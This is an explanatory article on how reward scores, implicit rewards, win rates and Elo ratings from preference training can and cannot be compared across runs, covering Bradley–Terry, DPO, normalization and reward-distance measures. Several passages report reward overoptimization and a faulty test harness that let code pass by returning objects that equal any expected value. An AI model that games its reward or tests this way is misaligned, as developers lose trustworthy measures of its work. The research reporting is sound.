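# Comparing reward and preference scores across training runs

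## What do reward scores, implicit rewards and win rates measure?

To make a chat model, developers usually train a language model to predict text, train it further on examples of good answers, and then adjust it to give more of the answers people prefer. This last stage, preference training, produces numbers such as reward scores, implicit rewards, win rates and Elo ratings. Developers use them to decide which saved version of a model (a checkpoint) to keep, and outsiders read them as evidence of quality or safety.

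Suppose run A ends at a mean reward of 3.1 and run B at 5.4. We can use these scores to judge which model is better only if both measure the same thing from the same starting point, and training guarantees neither.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The data are preference pairs, in which a labeler reads a prompt x and two responses to it and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking counted as one comparison. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so any model of such data has to allow the lower-scoring response to win sometimes.

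The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

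The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

This is a strong assumption. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A must then beat C about 78% of the time, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1). Real judges' preferences may not follow this rule. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as the extreme case, where no set of scores reproduces the preferences at all. Ten items have 45 pairwise probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them.

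A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces one number, the reward score, for a prompt and response together. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the fitting. Take a pair in which the labeler preferred y_w and rejected y_l. The Bradley–Terry model gives that choice the probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That comes to minimizing the average of

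loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.13 when the margin is 2 in the right direction, 0.69 when it is 0, and 2.13 when it is 2 in the wrong direction.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Because the two responses always answer the same prompt, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a prompt-dependent constant, here called the prompt offset.

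Researchers have to choose the zero point for a reward model's scores. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted theirs so that responses from the starting policy averaged 0. A policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Both choices are sensible, but a score of 3.1 means 3.1 above the average contractor answer under the first and 3.1 above the starting policy's average under the second.

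According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning, and using it as a safety filter requires a further calibration step. The algebra supports this reading over the looser one in Lambert's chapter, which at one point describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is "of high quality".

### The regularized objective and the implicit reward

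With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy π to produce high-scoring responses, while a penalty holds it near a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref. The objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is 0 when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy piles probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. The regularization strength β sets the price of that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

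This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 1 and 3, and β is 1. Multiplying each reference probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.8 × e = 2.17 and 0.2 × e³ = 4.02. Their sum Z is 6.19, and dividing each value by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.35 and 0.65.

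Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs this formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to train the policy straight from preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and two steps of algebra get there. First take logarithms of both sides:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Then solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

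The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with the two models can compute for any response. The other term, β log Z(x), is impractical to compute because Z sums over every possible response to the prompt. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces r with the implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on that loss.

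In the toy case the implicit rewards are log(0.35/0.8) = −0.82 and log(0.65/0.2) = 1.18. They still differ by 2, as the original rewards do, but each is lower than the original by β log Z, which is 1.82 here. The response with a reward of +1 therefore has a negative implicit reward. Adding 10 to both rewards would change neither the policy nor the implicit rewards.

Rewards of this form can represent the same preferences as rewards in general, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of equivalent reward functions contains one member of this form. But an implicit reward of 0 means only that the policy and the reference policy give the response the same probability, and we can infer little from it about whether the response is good.

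### Win rates, judges and Elo ratings

A win rate uses a judge's verdicts instead of scores. It is the share of prompts on which the judge, either a person or another model, prefers a model's response to an opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath show that it depends on the distribution of prompts, the model, the opponent (which they call the anchor) and the judge's preferences. They also prove that, up to an order-preserving transformation of the preference probabilities, it is the only evaluation that both respects those preferences and weights each response by how often the model produces it.

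A win rate depends on each part of the comparison, including the other model's prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, 85% of the time. They preferred the same InstructGPT model 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a few worked examples in its prompt.

Judges' standards can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People became harder to please,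 but their preferences between the models stayed stable, which is some reason to trust relative judgments over absolute ones.

Win rates and mean rewards are closely related, but they can favor different runs. Zhang and Ranganath note that if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, a policy's mean reward equals its average log odds of beating the opponent, plus a constant. Consider runs A and B again, this time with the same reward model and the same prompts. Suppose B's responses score 10 points higher than A's on 30% of the prompts and 1 point lower on the other 70%. B's mean reward is then 2.3 points higher, the same as the gap between 3.1 and 5.4. But under this model B wins only about 49% of the comparisons, because a win by 10 points counts as just one win.

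An Elo rating extends the win rate to many opponents. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model, but compares whole models instead of single responses. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess, a model's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its fitted strength, plus a constant. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, or a predicted win rate of 91%, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. The constant is arbitrary, so adding 200 to every rating would not change any prediction.

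The unit is also a convention, and it is easy to misread. Arena, as the site is now called, describes multiplying its Bradley–Terry coefficients by 400 and adding 1000 as a "purely cosmetic transformation". With the natural logarithms in the formulas on the same page, a 400-point lead would then correspond to a 73% win probability, well below the 91% on the standard Elo scale. The description may just omit a change of logarithm base, but a reader comparing points on two leaderboards would need to know which base each one uses.

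Chess federations update Elo ratings game by game, so the ratings can depend on the order of the games. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about the scientific literature, avoids this by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons together, as Chatbot Arena did before it.

All these scores, including a checkpoint's mean reward, also depend on the temperature used to sample responses. A model defines probabilities, and evaluators sample responses from them for a judge or reward model to score. At temperature 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely words, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly.

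### The scorer a run trains on

A run's reward can go up because the responses got better or because the policy drifted toward responses that the reward model overrates, and you can't tell which from the reward alone. So it matters whether a score comes from the training scorer or a held-out scorer. The training scorer is the reward model, judge or test whose score the run optimizes, which many papers call the "proxy". A held-out scorer is one that none of the compared runs was trained against.

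Gao and colleagues studied this difference in an experiment. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimized policies against these small models. The small models' scores kept rising while the large model's score rose at first and later fell, which they called overoptimization.

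The same pattern appears with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as policies moved further from the reference. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to the original design with a 70-billion-parameter held-out scorer. They treated KL divergence as a budget and found that the amount of preference data limits how much of that budget is worth using.

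The held-out scorer in the experiments of Gao and of Aouad is another reward model with its own errors, so the name "gold", which papers often use for it, slightly overstates its accuracy. It is still useful because it is independent of the run.

### What kind of scale is each score?

The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Measurement in Science*).

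An ordinal scale, such as the 1-to-10 scale of mineral hardness, gives only the order of items, so any transformation that keeps the order preserves all its information. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, and the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 140 and 86. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. In Kelvin the two temperatures are 333 and 303, a ratio of about 1.1.

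Taken as measures of how good a response or a model is, the scores can at best be the following.

| Score | What its zero means | Unit | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | Whatever the developer chose | Log odds of preference | Interval, within one prompt |
| Reward margin | Neither response preferred | Log odds of preference | Ratio |
| Implicit reward | Policy and reference policy agree on the response | Log odds of preference | Interval, within one prompt |
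| Win rate | The opponent always wins | Share of comparisons | Ordinal, against one opponent |
| Elo rating | Whatever the leaderboard chose | Points, by convention | Interval, within one set of contestants |

Two of these look stricter than they need to be. A win rate is a proportion, and as a count of verdicts it has a true zero. But it can't be read as an amount of quality, because going from 50% to 60% isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 85% to 95%. The implicit reward also has a true zero when used to measure how far training moved a response's probability. KL divergence, which also measures movement, has a true zero and a real unit.

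The interval readings are valid only if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the fitted gaps match how often people prefer one response to the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a single choice records the direction of a preference but not its strength. A reward model has to infer the strength by generalizing across many comparisons, and it can get the order right but the distances wrong, in which case its scores are only ordinal.

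If only the order of the scores is meaningful, which model has the higher mean can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, if one model's two responses score 3 and 3 and another's score 0 and 7, the second model has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. Taking the square root of every score keeps the responses in the same order, but gives the first model the higher mean, 1.73 against 1.32.

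Runs A and B each reported a mean, so the question about 3.1 and 5.4 already assumes an interval scale, and one that both runs share. Before anyone subtracts, they would want to know which of these differed between the runs:

- the scorer, meaning the reward model or judge that produced the numbers, and whether either run trained on it;
- the prompts, each of which may carry its own offset;
- the reference policy, which fixes the zero of every implicit reward and the starting point of every KL divergence;
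- β, which multiplies the implicit reward and also changes how far the policy moves;
- the temperature at which the developers sampled the responses;
- the opponent, if the number is a win rate, or the whole set of contestants, if it is an Elo rating.

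## Can scores from two reward models be put on one scale?

Suppose runs A and B, with mean rewards of 3.1 and 5.4, used different reward models. To compare them, we would have to convert one model's scores to the other's scale, as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. We would multiply by a factor to match the units and add a constant to match the zero points. Preference training doesn't determine the constant at all, and it constrains the factor only loosely.

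### What the preference data determine

If a reward model scores three responses to one prompt 0, 1 and 2, adding 5 to each score would fit the labels exactly as well, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Multiplying the scores changes those differences. A second model with scores of 5, 8 and 11 ranks the responses the same way, but its scores are 3 points apart instead of 1. For two adjacent responses, the first model predicts that people would prefer the higher-scored one 73% of the time, and the second predicts 95%.

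Data can settle that disagreement if the labelers sometimes contradict each other. Suppose they pick the better response of a pair 73% of the time. A gap of 1 then gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.58. A gap of 3 gives 0.86, because the 27% of labels that went the other way each have a loss of about 3. But if every labeler picks the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and less than 0.0001 at 10, so no gap is best.

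Label noise determines the unit of a reward model's scores. Where there is little noise, the unit depends on how the developer regularized training and when they stopped it. A team that discards close comparisons before training will tend to get larger score gaps than a team that keeps them, even if both reward models rank responses equally well.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for graded labels, which also record how much better a response is. Their method fits a reward model together with thresholds, which are the score gaps where one label changes to the next, such as from "slightly better" to "better". If some solution puts every training pair's score gap between the right thresholds, then multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so no finite solution minimizes the loss. The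 same argument applies to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which has one threshold, at 0.

In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores of preferred responses kept rising and those of rejected responses kept falling throughout training without regularization, on evaluation data as well. Noise in the real labels did not stop this drift, likely because a model of this size can memorize noisy labels when it passes over them several times. With a penalty on large thresholds, scores on the evaluation data settled at roughly 0 to 2 for preferred responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones. A stronger penalty made the scores slightly smaller in magnitude, so their scale depended partly on the researchers' choice of penalty.

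On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the graded method put 282 pairs in the wrong order, against 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. These counts can be compared directly because they don't depend on the scale of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average margin on the wrong pairs fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50, and take this to mean that the remaining errors are close calls. But a penalty that keeps scores small shrinks the margins on right and wrong pairs alike, so some of the 87% may come from a change of scale. Dividing each average by the same model's typical margin on correct pairs would show how much.

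### Repairs and their assumptions

The simplest fix is to recenter each model's scores so that the starting policy averages 0, as Gao and colleagues did. This works if the averages before and after training use the same prompts, because each prompt's offset is then in both averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

Recentering can fail badly if the prompts change. Suppose a reward model's offset is +4 on coding prompts and −4 on chat prompts, and the starting policy averages 0 on an even mix. If someone later scores the same policy on a set with 75% coding prompts, its average will be 2, so it will appear to have improved by 2 points without any training. Recentering also requires the runs to share a starting policy, because otherwise each run has its own zero.

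Recentering does not change the unit of the scores. To set the unit, the same team divided the scores of their large "gold" reward model by the scores' standard deviation, which gives them a variance of 1. If we do this to two reward models, we assume that the responses differ equally in quality under both. The prompt offsets are a problem here too, because they change the standard deviation. Suppose a model scores two responses +1 and −1 on each of two prompts. The standard deviation is 1, so dividing by it leaves the gap between the responses at 2. If we add 3 to both scores on one prompt and subtract 3 from both on the other, no preference changes, but the standard deviation rises to 3.16 and dividing by it shrinks the gap to 0.63.

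One way around this is to standardize within each prompt. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, describes how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, does this during training. The policy writes several answers to a prompt (eight in Fetanat's runs), and the method converts each answer's reward r_i into

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ),

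where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Scores of (0, 1, 2) and (5, 8, 11) give practically the same result, so the policy would learn the same thing from either. The assumption is that real differences in quality are equally large on every prompt. Eight nearly identical answers get the same spread as a group that contains both a brilliant answer and a harmful one. The result is also useless for tracking progress, because these standardized scores average 0 within every group, for good and bad checkpoints alike.

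In 2022, Gao and colleagues also had to rescale the scores of their smaller reward models. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels had no noise to set the unit of the smaller models' scores. After the experiments, they multiplied each small model's scores by a factor that made its predicted preferences match the gold model's probabilities as closely as possible. This is a form of probability calibration, and it assumes that the gold model's probabilities are right and that one factor suits all prompts. The vertical distance between the two curves in their overoptimization plots depends on this rescaling.

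Developers can also constrain the scores during training. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization penalizes the reward model when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. Because batches mix prompts at random, the penalty discourages large offsets on individual prompts as well as a large overall average. But it doesn't necessarily fix the unit of the scale, since a batch of pairs scored +1 and −1 sums to zero, and so does a batch scored +10 and −10. And if one reward model's training data contain better responses than another's, a score of zero represents a different level of quality in each model.

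Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, used min–max normalization. They trained policies on math problems under five reward systems, which ranged from a plain check of the final answer to a separate model that graded each reasoning step. Because raw rewards from these systems are not comparable, they converted each run's reward R into

(R − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

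taking the lowest and highest values from runs with the same reward system and a similar computing budget.

Min-max scaling keeps the order of runs within a group, but the scaled values depend on which runs are in it. Rewards of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a failed run with a reward of −10 changes those values to 0.75, 0.88 and 1. The best run in each group always gets 1, even if every run in that group is poor. So if two policies each score 1 under different reward systems, we can't tell from those scores which policy is better.

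Wilhelm and Kao mostly needed the order within each group, since they were studying how to divide computing power between generating answers, updating the policy and scoring. Their shared math test is more useful for comparing policies across reward systems. The best policy under each system solved between 69.8% and 71.4% of the 500 problems. With that many problems, the sampling error on each figure is about 2 points, so the test doesn't distinguish between the five systems.

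### Distances between reward functions

Another approach leaves the scores as they are and measures how differently two reward functions would guide a policy. This work comes from reinforcement learning in settings such as simulated robots, where an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. The three best-known measures, EPIC, DARD and STARC, all remove the parts of each reward function that cannot change which policy is best, normalize the size of what remains, and measure the distance between the two results.

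The part to remove is called potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is a discount on future rewards. If Φ is 0 at the end of an episode, the intermediate terms cancel over the episode and only −Φ(starting state) remains. For a language model the starting state is the prompt, so this remainder is an offset that depends only on the prompt.

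*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid judging a reward function only by the policy it produces. Suppose users prefer state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as users want, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state they like least.

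EPIC first replaces each reward by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential Φ cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for none and 1 for opposite rewards.

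For reward models that score whole responses, the equivalent is to subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, then correlate the results. If two models score the same three responses (0, 1, 2) and (5, 8, 11), subtracting the averages gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 3). These have a correlation of 1, so their distance is 0.

They can still produce different policies, because preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability and β is 1. By the formula for the optimal policy, the top response gets a probability of 67% under the scores (0, 1, 2) and 95% under (5, 8, 11). Multiplying the rewards by 3 has the same effect as dividing β by 3. Without the penalty, both would put everything on the top response. (GRPO's standardization also removes the difference,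 since it rescales the rewards before the penalty applies.)

What a small EPIC distance does promise is a limit on regret, which is the reward that a policy loses, by one reward function's measure, because it was optimized for the other. Gleave and colleagues prove that for two optimal policies

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the reward function and K reflects how well the sampled transitions cover what the optimized policies do.

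For language models, K can be so large that the limit is too loose to be useful. If an optimized policy gives a probability of one half to a response that appears once in a million samples, K is at least 500,000 by the same definition. Two reward models can agree on ordinary answers and disagree about the strange ones that heavy optimization finds.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out another weakness of EPIC. Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates transitions that could never happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function wasn't trained on anything like these transitions, so its output for them is close to arbitrary. The paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a model of the environment instead. In two simulated environments,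 DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC did.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces Standardised Reward Comparison, a distance that is also unaffected by changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Its guarantee is stronger than EPIC's. If one reward function favors the second of two policies, switching from the first to the second loses at most a constant times the STARC distance under the other reward function, measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies. There is a matching lower limit, so a large distance means that the loss is large for some such pair of policies.

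Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance can give a lower limit on lost reward in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference and no reward can be lost. STARC avoids this problem because researchers compute it for one environment, and the distance is 0 if actions make no difference there.

Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC. In a larger simulation with a robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for a random reward function was 1.38. The estimates put the reward functions in the expected order, but 0.90 on its own would have wrongly suggested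 that two equivalent reward functions were far apart.

A small distance is also a poor predictor of what a limited training run will produce. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) had language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots, then measured each function's EPIC distance to the benchmark's own reward. The written rewards were much closer to it than random ones, at about 0.2 to 0.3 against 0.65 on one set of tasks. But within a task, distance was almost uncorrelated with benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks. This is consistent with the theorems, because they limit how much worse one optimal policy can be than another, and these policies were trained on a fixed budget. With limited training, a reward function that differs from the benchmark's may be easier to learn from.

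Distances are most useful when they can be measured from a trusted reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for datasets that contain the true rewards, which human preference datasets seldom do. When the true rewards are missing, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance and trusting the larger groups, since several methods arrived at a similar result. That is reasonable when the models have different training data, but models trained on the same preference pairs may agree because they learned the same mistakes.

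### The same answers under five scorers

A more direct way to compare scorers is to give them all the same answers. Fetanat did this in November 2026 with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, trained with GRPO on either math or code. Each checkpoint generated 32 answers per problem, and every scorer graded the same answers. The measure was Pass@32, the share of problems for which a scorer accepts at least one of the 32 answers.

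Five scorers graded the math answers: an exact match with the reference answer, a match within a small numerical tolerance, a check for algebraic equality, and two language models as judges, with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters. The untrained model scored between 61% and 65%, depending on the scorer. All seven trained checkpoints improved by 28 to 33 points under every scorer. For each checkpoint, the five estimates of the gain were within 1.1 points of each other.

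The scorers agreed better on the gains than on the starting scores, which differed by about 3 points. The judges gave slightly higher scores than exact match both before and after training, so subtracting the base score removed most of the difference. Conditions for this recentering were good, since the scorers shared the same problems, the same starting model and the same unit, the share of problems solved. Agreement was also easier to get here than between reward models trained on preferences, because every scorer had the reference answer and three of the five used some form of comparing the final answer with it.

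On code, only the two judges' results were usable, and both gave the untrained model more than 95%:

| Training scorer | Strong judge (72B) | Weak judge (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 95.96% | 95.49% |
| Strong judge, seed 1 | 96.67% (+0.71) | 95.96% (+0.48) |
| Strong judge, seed 2 | 96.67% (+0.71) | 96.91% (+1.43) |
| Weak judge | 96.20% (+0.24) | 96.20% (+0.71) |

The strong judge gives the same score to the two runs trained on its own verdicts, and a lower score to the run trained on the weak judge's. The weak judge scores that run between the other two, which differ only in their random seed. The runs' gains amount to net changes of between one and six problems out of 421. Fetanat had not saved the verdicts on individual problems and could not calculate how uncertain the differences were, so the paper does not claim that training improved the model's code. Neither judge was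 a held-out scorer, since each judge's verdicts were used to train at least one of the runs.

Fetanat had also planned to run the code against tests, but an audit found four faults in the program that ran them. It never called the function that checks answers to HumanEval, one of the two test sets. It stored another dataset's tests as text and never ran them. The analysis scripts counted an answer that passed more than half its tests as a full pass. And a submitted program could return an object that compared as equal to whatever the test expected. Each fault could only turn failures into passes. Fetanat withheld the affected results and dropped three checkpoints whose training had rewarded code that didn't work. If training and evaluation share a faulty scorer, the score can rise without any improvement in the code, and rescaling the scores won't reveal the problem.

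A repaired version of the program gave another example of a difference that rescaling can't fix. At 32 answers per problem, it passed the untrained model on 43% of the code problems, while the strong judge accepted 96%. Most of the gap came from MBPP, one of the two test sets, where the program and the judge were grading different tasks because the prompts didn't give the function name that the tests called. With 128 answers per problem, adding the name to the prompts raised the model's pass rate on MBPP from 12.5% to 79.4%. On HumanEval, whose prompts do give the name, the judge was only about 5 to 7 points above the tests. An earlier version of the paper had concluded from the gap that the judge was far too generous.

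The code results also show why the starting score matters. If a scorer gives the base model 96%, the score can rise by at most 4 points, however much the model improves. Fetanat calls this remaining range headroom. The math scorers had 35 to 39 points of headroom, and the code judges had 4 or 5.

Counting each answer separately, instead of only the best of 32, gives more headroom from the same answers. The judges then gave the base model 84% and 81%, and the trained models scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher. The judges still ranked the trained models differently, but under either judge those models were less than 0.3 points apart. More headroom makes it possible to detect a large improvement, but not to rank models that are about equally good.

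The problem isn't limited to code. The strong judge gave another untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 95% on the math problems, where Qwen had plenty of room to improve. Whether the problem occurs depends on the combination of model, test, scorer and number of answers, and a developer can check for it by scoring the base model before training.

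## Does using one fixed reward model make checkpoints comparable?

Scoring every checkpoint of a run with the same frozen reward model gives all the scores the same unit. But comparing two checkpoints' mean scores can still be misleading if the checkpoints answered different prompts, or if the reward model overrates one checkpoint's responses more than the other's.

### When prompt offsets cancel

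We can write the score of response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) is the prompt offset. Let w(x) be the share of the evaluation that prompt x makes up, and let q̄₁(x) be checkpoint 1's average q on that prompt. Its mean score is then

Σ w(x) [q̄₁(x) + c(x)].

If checkpoint 2 answers the same prompts in the same proportions, the difference between the two means is

Σ w(x) [q̄₂(x) − q̄₁(x)].

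The offsets cancel, however large they are. If checkpoint 2's evaluation uses different proportions v(x), the difference in means also contains

Σ [v(x) − w(x)] c(x),

which has nothing to do with either checkpoint.

This extra term can reverse the order of two checkpoints. Here are their scores on a recipe prompt and a legal prompt:

| | Recipe prompt | Legal prompt | Mean, 50% recipes | Mean, 75% recipes |
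|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Checkpoint 2 scores 0.5 higher on both prompts, so it wins when both checkpoints are scored on the same mix. But if the team scores checkpoint 1 on 75% recipes and checkpoint 2 on 50%, checkpoint 1 appears to win by 4.0 to 3.5. A reward model that scored every recipe response 4 points lower would fit the preference data equally well. Checkpoint 1 would then average 1.0 and checkpoint 2 would average 1.5 on any mix, so checkpoint 2 would win even if the mixes differed.

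Training logs usually show the mean reward on each step's own batch of prompts, so the prompts change between steps even when the reward model is fixed. If the batches are random, this only adds noise, but if the developer moves from easy prompts to hard ones, the mean reward can fall while the policy improves.

The mix of prompts also matters when both checkpoints answer the same prompts, because a checkpoint can improve on one kind of prompt and get worse on another. Suppose checkpoint 2 gains 2 points on recipes and loses 1 point on legal questions. It is ahead by 0.5 points on an even mix, but behind by 0.4 points if 20% of the prompts are recipes and the rest are legal questions. The offsets cancel in both cases, so the reversal comes from a real trade-off between the two kinds of prompt.

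### Do differences between prompts carry information?

Preference pairs don't determine the offsets, so the offsets could be arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on a task where offsets matter: picking the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts, as developers do when they filter training data.

Their main pool had four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers scored the whole pool with a reward model, kept the top 30% of responses, and averaged the human ratings of those responses. Because this method ranks responses to different prompts together, a prompt's offset can move all four of its responses into or out of the selection.

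Responses selected by the raw scores of six reward models had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centering the scores meant subtracting from each one the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, written by two other language models. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. Centering replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. The responses it added had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, while those it removed had average ratings of 3.15 to 3.31.

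So the raw scores partly reflected differences in response quality between prompts. This was also true of the three models, out of six, that were trained on preference pairs, which lost 0.15 to 0.33 points after centering. This is probably because a reward model uses the same network for every prompt. If it learns within prompts to score clear, correct answers higher, it will probably give all four answers high scores when all four are clear and correct.

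But the offsets are only partly informative. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Using a fixed score as a pass mark is therefore risky. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one part of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

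Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained three versions of a reward model on the ratings themselves. The first was trained to match each prompt's average rating, the second was trained to match averages shuffled between prompts, and the third had no target for the average. With 1.7-billion-parameter models and five training seeds, the first version's selections had ratings 0.11 points higher than the second's and 0.12 points higher than the third's. The third was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt, with 76.1% of pairs in the right order against 75.3% for the first. A benchmark of preference pairs would therefore have scored the third version higher than the first, even though it was worse at choosing across prompts.

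Centering on shared reference responses doesn't change the comparison between two checkpoints that answer the same prompts, because it subtracts the same amount from both means. If the checkpoints answer different prompts, centering removes the offsets but also any real differences in quality between the prompts. The centered means measure each checkpoint's improvement over the reference responses, and some prompts leave more room for improvement than others.

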